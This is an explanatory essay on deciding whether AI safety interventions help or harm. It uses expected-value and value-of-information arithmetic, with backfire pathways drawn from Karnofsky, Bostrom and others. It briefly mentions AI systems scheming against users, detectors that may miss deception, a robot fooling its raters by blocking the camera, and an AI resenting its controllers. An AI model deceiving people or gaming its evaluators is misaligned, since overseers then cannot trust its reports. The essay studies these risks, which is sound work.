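# When to find out whether an AI safety intervention helps or harms before scaling it

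## What it means not to know whether an intervention helps or harms

An AI safety intervention is an effort to make artificial intelligence safer, such as a training method that keeps a model honest, a research programme, a law on large computing clusters or a public campaign. Funders, laboratories and governments support these interventions because they expect them to reduce the harm that AI does. Some could increase that harm instead, and the people who pay for them often cannot tell which ones.

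The worry extends to work that looks benign. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, gave alignment research as an example. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, which includes catching systems that scheme against their users. A new way of catching them might work as hoped. But even if every experiment behind it was sound, it might do harm by drawing people away from a rival method that would have worked better, or by leading a company to believe it has solved a problem when it hasn't.

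### The net effect and its baseline

The net effect of an intervention, V, is the total value of what happens with the intervention at full scale minus the total value of what would have happened without it. The intervention helps if the sign of V is positive and harms if it is negative.

The baseline in that subtraction is how the world would have developed without the programme, which is easy to confuse with the world as it stands on the day of the decision. Other researchers would have carried on, the money would have gone somewhere else and AI would have kept improving. In Karnofsky's example, a mediocre detector of scheming is an improvement if there would otherwise have been no way to detect it, but a loss if the same people would otherwise have built a good detector.

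V also needs a time horizon. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, put the odds that good technical safety work helps at about 60/40 if it is judged after 20 to 50 years, and nearer 51/49 if it is judged by everything that happens over a billion years. Karnofsky agreed that a narrower aim makes 60/40 more reasonable, but for the long-run aims that bring most people into the field, he thought the truth was "worse than 51/49". These figures are informed impressions, not estimates worked out from data. They still show that the same project can have different odds, even when people agree on the facts, because the horizon changes what V measures. Evidence can't show a funder whether a project helps until the funder has chosen a horizon.

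### A programme with 70/30 odds

A funder faces sign uncertainty when they give real weight both to the intervention helping and to it harming. This differs from being unsure how big V is without doubting that it is positive. Suppose a programme has a 70% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, after accounting for its costs. Dropping it gives 0. A unit is a fixed amount of whatever the funder cares about.

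The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For this programme that is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40. The programme itself will end at either plus 100 or minus 100, but a funder who made many bets like this one would average about 40 per programme. A funder who cares only about that average should prefer scaling the programme to dropping it, despite the 30% chance of harm.

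An intervention that is more likely to help than harm can still have a negative expected value. If the harm were 300 units instead of 100, the same 70/30 programme would have an expected value of 70 − 90, or −20. The odds of help versus harm also don't measure how much is at stake. Wiblin thought it overwhelmingly likely that any given piece of safety work ultimately makes no difference. If the original programme had a 90% chance of no effect, with the remaining 10% split 70/30, its expected value would fall from 40 to 4, but the sign of any effect would be just as uncertain.

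The 70% is a prior probability, which the funder assigns before seeing new evidence. Of 100 programmes of this type, 70 would help and 30 would harm. If a small trial would reveal a particular warning sign in 7 of the helpful programmes and 20 of the harmful ones, a funder who sees the sign knows that the programme is one of those 27. Only 7 of them help, so the probability that the programme helps drops from 70% to about 26%. If the sign does not appear, the programme is one of the other 73, of which 63 help, and the probability rises to about 86%. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two updated figures must average to 70%, because a funder who expects further evidence to lower the figure on average should lower it already.

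Information is valuable to a decision-maker through the choices it could change. A funder who would scale the programme whatever the trial turned up gains nothing from the trial, however well the researchers run it. A funder who would stop on seeing the warning escapes the harm in the cases where the warning is right, and gives up some good in the cases where it is a false alarm. The value of information is the average improvement from choosing after the news instead of before it. Here the difference between size and sign starts to matter in practice. Compare a second programme that will do either 10 or 70 units of good, with equal chances. Its expected value is also 40, and its funder is also quite unsure of the result, but if the only alternative is to drop it then learning the true figure changes nothing, because both figures are better than 0. In the 70/30 programme the same knowledge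 would reverse the decision three times in ten. (Size does matter once another programme competes for the same money.)

### Facts that decide the sign

A figure like the 30% usually reflects an unsettled question about the world. For example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a technology like earlier ones, and warns that drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI could make things much worse if that premise is wrong. On this view, whether such a measure helps or harms depends on what sort of thing AI turns out to be, so the essay makes reducing uncertainty a top policy goal.

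*Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how safety work could backfire, reproduces another interview from late 2025 in which Wiblin described a similar dependence. Keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies may make it easier to prevent people from losing control of it, but it also gives a few people great power. Wiblin noted that informed people's estimates of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and that discussion has not brought them together. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy of concentration halves this risk but adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad seizure of power. Someone who puts the initial risk of losing control at 50% would expect the policy to remove 25 points of risk and add one, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would expect it to remove only 0.05 points and add one. The policy breaks even at an initial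 risk of 2%. Both people may feel quite sure whether the policy helps or harms, but a government listening to both is left uncertain.

### Four choices

A funder, laboratory or government that could go ahead with the 70/30 programme has four choices.

One option is to scale now, which means running the programme at a size large enough for most of its net effect to occur. This has an expected net effect of 40 units and a 30% chance of harm.

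Before deciding, the funder can delay the programme while researchers run laboratory tests, examine the record of similar efforts or work through the arguments. Waiting has a drawback if the programme would do less good by starting later.

A funder who scales in stages starts with a small version of the programme, reviews the results at each stage, and then either enlarges the programme or ends it. The funder can learn things from the small version that no outside study would show, but running it can also cause some of the harm the funder is trying to find out about.

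The funder can also drop the programme, which has a value of 0 by definition because dropping it is the baseline. A value of 0 does not mean that a world without the programme is safe.

When a funder has many programmes, good and bad luck partly cancel out. Karnofsky accepted in the 80,000 Hours interview that doubling all safety work at once would probably have better odds than any single project, because the noise shrinks as the number of projects grows. If 25 unrelated programmes each have a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of harming, the chance that the harmful ones outnumber the helpful ones is just under 2%. At 51/49, it takes about 10,000 programmes to get the chance that low. But many safety programmes depend on the same few unknowns, such as whether concentrated power is worse than lost control, so they are liable to be wrong together.

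### Where the question came from

In July 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a talk called *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. He asked the audience to imagine someone walking through a forest, fine-tuning their route by compass, who then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. All their careful adjustments are now worthless. Bostrom called this kind of discovery a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn our conclusion about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account.

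Such considerations can come in series, each reversing the one before. In Bostrom's example, a funder is deciding whether to support nanotechnology. The first argument is that the funder should, because it would bring better medicine and clean energy. The、second is that the funder shouldn't, because it could also yield terrible weapons. The third favors funding again, because someone will build it anyway and responsible people should get there first. The fourth is that responsible people are already ahead, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare. Bostrom continued for several more steps and saw no reason to think that the series ended where he stopped.

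He therefore suggested asking for the sign of some feature of the world before asking how to change it. He put the question as "Do we want more or less of it?" Several answers were not obvious. He thought slower progress in computer hardware was probably better, because it would leave more time to prepare for machine intelligence. He found it very hard to tell the sign of economic growth. Even a mailing list that saves a computer science department some time might do net harm, if its main effect is to bring AI sooner. He did want faster progress on controlling AI, which is close to the work whose sign Karnofsky would question eleven years later.

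Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign", a remark that later writers took up. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 29*, the final chapter recommends strategic analysis, above all the search for considerations that could reverse the sign of important interventions. In the talk, Bostrom also advised funding more analysis and avoiding hasty action, particularly when it can't be undone. He recommended changing an estimate by less than a striking new argument seems to demand, since another such argument may follow.

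Five years later Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson quoted Bostrom's remark and used it to argue that the field of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, should give priority to strategy research. By this they meant high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. They described the field's condition as strategic uncertainty, meaning that people in it did not know which actions are valuable in expectation, which are insignificant and which are harmful, and they inferred that there was valuable information to gain. They also gave sign uncertainty as a reason to be wary of learning by doing. Talking to policymakers is the best way to find out how receptive they are, but a clumsy approach could make governments take the risk less seriously, and that may be hard to reverse. Analysis is further removed from action and leaves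 more chances to catch a mistake.

Rozendal and colleagues set conditions on their case for strategy research. The information must be obtainable with reasonable effort. The research needs time to produce useful results, so a strong belief that dangerous AI is close favours acting on the best current guess. Someone may also have to act early because others are about to do something irreversible, such as adopting a premature national AI policy. The article gives no estimate of how valuable a given piece of research would be, and no test of whether strategy research has tended to be right about which interventions help or harm. Rozendal and colleagues wrote it partly to explain why they were founding Convergence, a strategy research organisation, so they had a stake in its conclusion.

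A follow-up, *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020), divides the research into four parts: mapping the possible actions and consequences, combining actions into strategies, modeling what causes what, and ranking the strategies by expected value. One of its mapping questions is "How could x-risk reduction efforts backfire?" In the comments, MichaelA suspected that people think mapping is easier than it is, because they can easily list some consequences without noticing that an important one is missing.

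That suspicion leads towards a much less hopeful view of research. In work from Bostrom to the 2019 article, doubt about whether an intervention helps or harms makes research unusually valuable, because a good study can prevent harm that a funder would otherwise pay for. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, and so cannot compare the overall expected value of different strategies. If some uncertainty about the sign is irreducible in this way, research and waiting gain little, and the funder later faces the same choice.

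Karnofsky's remarks lend some support to both sides. He expected the odds to move closer to "50+ε%", just above even, as people discover more considerations. A funder who believes him should start below 70% today rather than wait for the estimate to fall, because a current probability should equal the average of the probabilities the funder expects to hold later. But near-even odds do not settle whether a study could help. A coin hidden under a cup also has even odds of being heads, and lifting the cup would show which side is up.

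The right view may well differ between programmes. If the 30% chance of harm reflects the possibility that a detector misses certain kinds of deception, researchers can build deceptive models and count how many it misses. But it is hard to name an experiment that would change that figure if the concern is that people would govern the next billion years worse than AI systems would.

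## Listing the ways an intervention could backfire and setting a starting probability

A vague worry that a programme might do harm becomes easier to work with when the funder splits it into pathways. A pathway is one causal route from the programme to a good or bad result, and a backfire pathway is a route by which work meant to help does harm. The net effect is the sum of what the pathways contribute:

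V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

For each term the funder writes down a direction, a size and the unknown that decides them. Suppose the 70/30 programme is a project to build the detector of scheming AI from Karnofsky's example. With invented numbers, the entries might be:

| Pathway | Contribution to V | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| People catch scheming that they would otherwise have missed | +120 | How common scheming is (taken as known here) |
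| The research also makes AI more capable | −20 | How soon others would have made the same advance (taken as known here) |
| A company trusts the detector too much | 0 or −200 | Whether the detector has a serious blind spot (30% chance) |

The total is +100 without a blind spot and −100 with one. The funder's doubt about the sign comes entirely from the possible blind spot, so a study should look there. The added capability certainly does harm in this example, but doubling that harm would give totals of +80 and −120, still one positive and one negative.

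### What belongs on the list

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, June 2026) collects the risks of backfiring that seemed serious enough to worry about. Schmied knew of no good list for the whole field. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers only alignment research, but in more detail.

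Capability spillover happens when safety work also makes AI systems more capable or brings them sooner. For instance, interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network to work out what it has learned, partly to catch deception. Guest and colleagues cite a team that credited such research with inspiring its method for letting models handle longer inputs, but they doubt that accidents like this matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable on purpose. Warnings about AI can have the same effect, as concern about its dangers played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of the effect depends on how much sooner an advance arrives than it would have anyway, which is hard to judge even afterwards, as the long dispute over research on learning from human feedback shows. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks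 and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to report effects on general capabilities next to their safety results, so that readers can see whether total risk went down.

False reassurance does harm when a real or apparent success stops people from taking other precautions. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled the people rating it by putting its gripper between the object and the camera. A genuine fix can also mislead. Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in public in 2023, which made many more people aware of alignment problems and did little damage. Microsoft could probably have prevented the misbehavior with existing methods. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may be better off because it didn't, since those methods might not work on more capable systems and their success would have hidden the problem.

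Schmied thinks governance work has especially variable results because a bad law or a worsening conflict between great powers could easily outweigh a policy's intended benefits. Activism can also polarise people against the cause. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky thought this more likely in AI than in global health, because almost everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while any goal in AI has some coalition working towards the opposite.

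Concentration of power belongs on nearly every project's list. Karnofsky pointed out that most policies move power towards the centre or away from it, and that even alignment research shapes policy by affecting how tractable the problem looks. Whether this counts for or against a project depends on whether a takeover by AI would be worse than one by people, and Schmied lists the possibility that a takeover by people would be worse. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner is also more useful to an owner who wants mass surveillance, which Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem.

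Schmied also considers the AI systems themselves. If advanced AI behaves rather like a person playing a role, attempts to control it could lead it to dislike its "oppressors". AI systems may also matter morally. If they do, methods of controlling them could seriously harm them, and preventing human extinction would be worth less than most people assume, because the lives of the remaining AI systems would also count.

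A funder can sometimes change a term by redesigning the programme instead of studying it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a market in which one company creates a general-purpose AI and specialists adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists make the AI safer and better than it would be without regulation. The result is theoretical and not based on data from actual laws, but a government that found it convincing could write the law to cover both groups.

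The list is surely incomplete, and leaving a pathway out of the sum has the same effect as setting it at zero. Schmied noted that every entry had been familiar for several years, but still thought it unlikely that people knew of all the pathways.

### When safety research makes deployment more likely

Guest and colleagues call one pathway the dangerous valley. A developer weighs its own gains from deploying an AI system against its own losses, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose the developer will deploy if the chance of catastrophe is under 15%, while society as a whole would accept no more than 1%. If the chance is 20%, the developer holds the system back. Research that lowers it to 12% makes the system safer but also leads the developer to deploy it, so society faces a 12% risk where it previously faced none. Similarly, Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking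 AI an Existential Risk?*, worries less about agents that visibly misbehave, since they are of little use to anyone, than about agents that behave well enough to be attractive without being safe.

A funder usually can't tell exactly where a developer will draw the line, and has to work with probabilities. Let d be the chance that the developer deploys the system and c the chance of catastrophe given deployment. The risk is

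R = d × c

With d at 50% and c at 20%, the risk is 10%. Suppose research cuts c to 12%. If d stays at 50%, the risk drops to 6%. But a safer system is more tempting to deploy, and if d rises to 90%, the risk is 10.8%, slightly higher than before. The research breaks even at a deployment chance of about 83%, where d × 12% equals 10%.

Write d′ and c′ for the values after the research. It reduces risk when d′ × c′ is less than d × c, or equivalently when

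d′/d < c/c′

The research helps as long as it raises the chance of deployment by a smaller factor than it reduces the danger. Cutting the danger from 20% to 12% reduces it by a factor of 1.67, so the chance of deployment can rise from 50% to as much as 83%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, some research can't backfire through this pathway. With deployment starting at 50%, research that cut c below 10% would help even if it made deployment certain. If the developer was already 90% likely to deploy, the cut to 12% would help whatever happened to deployment, because the chance of deployment would have to reach 150% to cancel the benefit.

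We can use the same model to add pathways without counting anything twice. Suppose d rises to 70%, so that the risk falls from 10% to 8.4%. At the old deployment rate, the safer system removes 50% × 8 points, or 4 points of risk. The extra 20 points of deployment add back 20% × 12%, or 2.4 points, so the net reduction is 1.6 points. A funder who estimated both effects separately from the starting point would multiply the extra deployment by the old danger of 20%, get 4 points of added risk, and wrongly conclude that the research achieves nothing.

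The model treats non-deployment as riskless, which is its most doubtful assumption. A developer that holds back may leave the field to a less careful rival, or the world may go without AI's help against other dangers. Let n be the chance of catastrophe without deployment, so that the risk is d × c + (1 − d) × n. As long as n is below c′, research that leaves n unchanged helps when

d′ < d × (c − n)/(c′ − n)

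In the example, an n of 2% raises the break-even point from 83% to 90%. At 4% it reaches 100%, and the research can no longer backfire in this way. The model also leaves out the benefits of a safe deployment, which is another reason not to count every extra deployment as a loss.

It also ignores competition between developers. The 2026 forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that cautious companies will adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones skip the measures and pull ahead. Suppose a cautious and a reckless company each have a 50% chance of building the decisive system, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious one builds it and 20% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 15%. If new measures cut the cautious company's chance of catastrophe to 5% but also cut its chance of building the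 system to 30%, the overall risk rises to 15.5%. The post concedes that even the worst companies may adopt some of the research, and that safety measures may not slow anyone down much. If the cautious company's chance of building the system fell only to 40%, the overall risk would drop to 14%.

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) objects to another of the model's assumptions, that the size of the catastrophe is fixed. Chalk helps a rock climber get higher, but if she still falls, the fall is worse. Likewise, a safety measure might only postpone an AI failure until the system is more powerful. If a late failure would be ten times as bad as an early one, the measure has to prevent failure altogether more than 90% of the time to be worthwhile.

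### How much of the benefit people give back

People often take more risk when they are made safer, which economists call risk compensation. In the example above, the rise in the chance of deployment from 50% to 70% cancelled 2.4 of the 4 points of benefit, so compensation was 60%. At an 83% chance of deployment, it would cancel the whole benefit, and above that the intervention would increase risk overall.

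The forum essay *notes on risk compensation* shows that a perfectly rational laboratory can respond to more safety work by increasing capability so much that catastrophe becomes more likely. In its model, the laboratory chooses a level of capability C, given an amount of safety work S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The laboratory values survival at C + k, where k is the value of life without the new AI, and catastrophe at zero. Its best choice is C = S − k, so once S reaches k, each addition to safety work makes catastrophe more likely. If S equals k, the laboratory builds nothing and survival is certain. The chance of survival falls to 61% if S is twice k, and to 47% if S is four times k.

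That result depends on the laboratory always gaining from more capability. If capability stops being useful beyond 3k, the laboratory stops there and can't compensate for any more safety work. Survival then falls to a low of 47% when S is 4k and recovers to 78% when S is 12k. The essay compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, fewer people would die in crashes because nobody would use them. But once flying had become common, further safety work made each flight much safer.

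The essay nevertheless concludes that risk compensation is probably only partial in most cases. When researchers measure the results of making something safer, they usually find some improvement. People often had little caution to give up. They also take time to adjust, and accidents are rarer in the meantime. The essay offers no estimate for AI, and the delay in adjustment makes the eventual effect hard to measure.

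This pathway therefore depends on how much AI developers are holding back, which is unknown. One reader of the essay doubted that they were showing any meaningful restraint. If they aren't, safety work helps in the straightforward way. The essay's author largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to matter more once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

The effect may also differ between safety problems. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI with a flaw they can see and understand. Fixing such a flaw removes their reason to wait, which leaves less time to work on obscure problems that would not have stopped them. In the model, d rises a lot while c falls only a little. Making an obscure problem visible would lower d instead. A commenter objected that visible problems don't seem to stop anyone.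 About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

### Turning the list into a probability

After finishing the list, the funder estimates the probability that the programme's total effect is positive. In the detector example this is 70%, because only the blind spot could make the total negative. If an unrelated problem also had a 20% chance of making it negative, the programme would help only if it avoided both problems, which has a probability of 70% × 80%, or 56%. A high figure from a short list is therefore suspect. Unexpected benefits would raise the figure, but the people proposing a programme have usually looked for those already.

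Karnofsky thinks the long-run odds are worse than 51/49, partly because he believes people will always tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are. He said that whenever he returns to an intervention, he has new thoughts about how it might be good or bad. He works on AI safety anyway because so much is at stake, calling it "51/49 on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity".

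The arithmetic can support Karnofsky's position. A 51/49 project that could do 10,000 units of either good or harm is worth 200 units in expectation, while a 95/5 project with 100 units at stake is worth 90. But a small mistake about the odds would undo the argument. At 49/51 the larger project is worth −200 units, and no one can estimate such odds to within two percentage points. Karnofsky accepts that his own impact may turn out to be negative. He thinks AI is probably the most valuable cause to work on, though not by orders of magnitude, and he recommends farm animal welfare or global poverty to people who want a smaller but more reliable benefit. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company. That is a reason to be cautious about his case for working there, although his low estimate of the odds does little to serve that interest.

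Others start higher. Schmied put the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%, but stressed that this could easily change. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published the *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a calculator for comparing charitable projects that allows by default for AI projects to backfire. Its placeholder values for a very large project gave a 97.3% chance of no effect, with the remainder split 70/30 between help and harm. Rethink Priorities warned that such inputs can make people feel they have accounted for their ignorance when they haven't. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, their expected value could be massively negative even if they usually helped.

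Karnofsky's figure is for single projects over the very long run, Schmied's is a retrospective judgment of a whole field, and Rethink Priorities' is a default that users could change. None of these figures is based on a count of past projects that helped or harmed. A funder who starts at 70% should be able to say which entries on the list justify going above 50%.

### When several funders could act alone

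The starting probability should also reflect what other people think. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can launch a project without the others' consent. All of them want the common good and judge the project independently, with some error. Since one approval is enough, the most optimistic member decides, and harmful projects go ahead too often. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some, thinking that a few could do little harm, and they ruined large areas of farmland.

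If each of N funders has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one launches it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five funders independently consider a project that should be refused, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The project therefore has about an 83% chance of going ahead, even though each funder is right 70% of the time.

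The curse also affects how likely a funder should think a proposal is to be good. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that funders recognise both good and harmful ones correctly 70% of the time. A funder who approves of a proposal without knowing anyone else's opinion should think it 70% likely to be good. If four others have examined it and judged it harmful, the probability falls to about 7%. Even a funder who hasn't heard from the others has reason for caution, because their decision only matters if all the others refuse to launch the project. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each funder should be in a model where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should proceed on any estimate above zero, but with two potential actors the estimate should exceed 0.54, and with four it should exceed 1.

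Sharing evidence before deciding can remove some of the errors. The five funders can also vote. Requiring a majority cuts the chance of launching a harmful project from 83% to 16%, but good projects, which almost always find at least one supporter, then go ahead only 84% of the time. Letting any member veto a project causes the opposite problem, and too many good projects fail.

History gives some reason not to defer too readily. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and that much progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues respond to such examples by suggesting that people may remember the successes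 of those who acted alone better than the failures. They add that earlier societies may have been so deferential that excess independence helped them, though it may not now.

The fall from 70% to 7% also assumes that the four other funders reached their decisions independently. If they all relied on the same mistaken report, their refusals together are little more evidence than a single refusal, which would lower the figure only to 50%. If they turned the programme down because they had no money left, their refusals are not evidence that it would do harm, and the funder can stay at 70%.

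## Calculating what it would be worth to know the sign

Suppose an adviser who is never wrong could tell the funder of the 70/30 programme exactly what V is before they decided whether to scale. The most the funder should give up for that advice is also the most that any study of V could be worth to their decision, because no study could tell them more.

With the adviser's help, the funder scales the programme if V is positive and drops it if V is negative, so they get max(V, 0), the larger of V and 0. They don't know in advance which answer they will hear, so the programme with advice is worth the expected value of that amount, E[max(V, 0)].

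Without the adviser, the funder has to make one choice to cover every case. Scaling is worth E[V] and dropping is worth 0, so the better of the two is worth max(E[V], 0). The value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the difference:

EVPI = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

For the 70/30 programme, perfect information would give the funder a 70% chance of 100 units and a 30% chance of 0, an average of 70. Scaling without it is worth an average of 40, so the information is worth 30 units.

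To compare that value with the price of a study, the funder needs to know how much good the money would do elsewhere. If $1 million does 5 units of good elsewhere, the funder should refuse any study of this programme that costs more than $6 million. A cheaper study may still not be worth its price, because it will be less reliable than the adviser.

### Harm avoided and good recovered

There is a shorter way to reach the 30. A funder who would otherwise scale the programme changes course only if the adviser reports harm. That happens 30% of the time and saves 100 units. Whenever E[V] is positive, the formula reduces to the expected harm avoided:

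EVPI = E[max(−V, 0)]

This works because V always equals its good part, max(V, 0), minus its harmful part, max(−V, 0). Subtracting E[V] from E[max(V, 0)] therefore leaves the expected harmful part, E[max(−V, 0)].

If a funder would otherwise drop the programme, learning the sign changes their decision only when the programme helps. Then max(E[V], 0) is 0, and the value of perfect information is E[max(V, 0)], the expected good recovered. If the 70/30 programme would do 300 units of harm when it fails, its expected value is −20 and the funder drops it. The adviser would let them go ahead in the 70% of cases where it helps, which is worth 70 units. This is more than twice as much as before, because the funder would otherwise give up a programme that usually works.

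When there are only two possible results, the value of perfect information is the smaller of the expected good and the expected harm:

| Chance of helping | Gain if it helps | Loss if it harms | Expected value of scaling | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 30% | 100 | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| 70% | 100 | 300 | −20 | 70 |
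| 75% | 100 | 300 | 0 | 75 |

Knowing the sign is worth most when scaling and dropping the programme have the same expected value. If the possible gain and loss are equal, this happens when the programme is as likely to help as to harm. If the loss would be three times the gain, it happens when the programme has a 75% chance of helping, so learning the sign can be very valuable even to a funder who thinks the programme will probably help.

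The value of knowing the sign also depends on the size of the stakes. The 51/49 project with 10,000 units at stake has an expected value of only 200 units, but knowing its sign would be worth 4,900. At the 60/40 odds that Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview, the project is worth 2,000 units and knowing its sign is worth 4,000. Knowing the sign is worth less if the project will probably make no difference. With Rethink Priorities' default odds, which include a 97.3% chance of no effect, the project would be worth 108 units and knowing its sign would be worth 81.

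### When V could take many values

Most programmes have more than two possible results. A funder can often describe their beliefs with a bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution, which has a mean m and a standard deviation s. The mean is their best estimate of V. The standard deviation measures how unsure they are, and V has about a two-thirds chance of lying within s of the mean. In this case

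EVPI = s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, which is e^(−z²/2)/√(2π), and |m| is m without its sign. Φ(−|m|/s) is the area in the tail on the far side of zero from m, which is the probability that the funder's present choice is wrong. If m is positive, the formula gives the average harm, counting every helpful result as zero.

With m at 10 and s at 50, m/s is 0.2. The curve's height there is 0.391 and the tail has an area of 0.421, so the value is 50 × 0.391 − 10 × 0.421, or about 15.3. The same calculation for three different means gives:

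| Best estimate m, with s = 50 | Chance that scaling does harm | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 42% | 15.3 |
| 50 | 16% | 4.2 |

If the funder with a best estimate of 50 were twice as unsure (s = 100), the chance of harm would rise to 31% and the value of perfect information would rise from 4.2 to 19.8.

The statistician Robert Schlaifer published a solution of this kind in 1959. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) applies it to an oil company considering a well. The company's best estimate of the profit is $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so it has a 31% chance of losing money. Perfect information would be worth $3.96 million to a company that cares only about the average result, and $4.90 million to one with a moderate dislike of risk. Bickel also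 warns that a $2 million seismic survey is not necessarily worthwhile just because it costs less than perfect information would be worth.

More uncertainty does not always make information more valuable. Suppose that the 70/30 programme, if it helps, is equally likely to do 50 or 150 units of good, instead of exactly 100. The funder is now less sure of V, but perfect information is still worth 30, because the added uncertainty is only between positive values.

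These methods came out of business statistics. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to apply probability and utility theory to practical questions about sampling, such as how much data is worth paying for. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard contrasted the approach with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by probabilities alone. If a programme is equally likely to help or harm, learning which it does always conveys one bit in Shannon's sense, but that information is worth half a unit if the programme could do 1 unit of good or harm, and 5,000 units if it could do 10,000.

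### Deciding which unknown to ask about

The adviser might know only one of the quantities that determine V. Health economists call the value of that advice the expected value of partial perfect information. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) recommends using it to decide which uncertain quantities to study.

The sign of the detector of scheming AI depended on a possible blind spot. Suppose the funder is now also unsure about the added capability, and thinks that entry is equally likely to be 0 or −40 instead of exactly −20. Learning that it was −40 would lower the detector's expected value from 40 to 20, and learning that it was 0 would raise it to 60. The funder would scale the detector in either case, so the answer is worth nothing to this decision. Learning whether there is a blind spot is worth 30, as much as learning both answers. The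 funder is less sure about capability (even odds) than about the blind spot (70/30), so if they simply studied whatever they were least sure of, they would study capability, which can't change their decision.

A funder who considers studies one at a time can also reject studies that would be worth doing together. Imagine a programme that does 100 units of good but may have two independent flaws. Each flaw has a 20% chance of being present and would reduce the good by 80 units. A funder who learned that one flaw was present would still expect 4 units of good and would go ahead, so information about either flaw alone is worth nothing. But there is a 4% chance that both flaws are present, which would bring the total to −60, so learning about both is worth 2.4 units.

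Some doubts about the sign concern values rather than facts. Two funders could agree on the chances of a takeover by AI and a takeover by people, and still be unsure which would be worse. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that, under fairly broad conditions, someone who is uncertain about their own values can expect to gain by working them out more precisely before choosing. In their example, an arborist and a baker are ready to fight over a rare orange until they realise that one mainly wants the seeds and the other the rind.

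### The next best use of the money

The zero in the formula stands for dropping the programme, but a funder may have something better to do with the money. If their best alternative is worth t units, measured from the same baseline, the formula becomes

EVPI = E[max(V, t)] − max(E[V], t)

If the funder of the 70/30 programme has an alternative worth 20, they would switch to it on hearing bad news and get 20 instead of nothing. This raises the value of perfect information from 30 to 36. That value peaks at 42 when the alternative is worth 40, the same as scaling the programme. If the alternative is worth 100 or more, the information is worth nothing, because no finding about the programme would make it the better choice. For a bell-shaped prior, the funder makes the same adjustment by replacing m with m − t.

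Learning the size of a programme's benefit can also be worthwhile when the funder has a better alternative. If the funder of the programme that will do either 10 or 70 units of good has an alternative worth 30, they should drop the programme if it will do only 10. Finding out which figure is correct is therefore worth 10 units on average.

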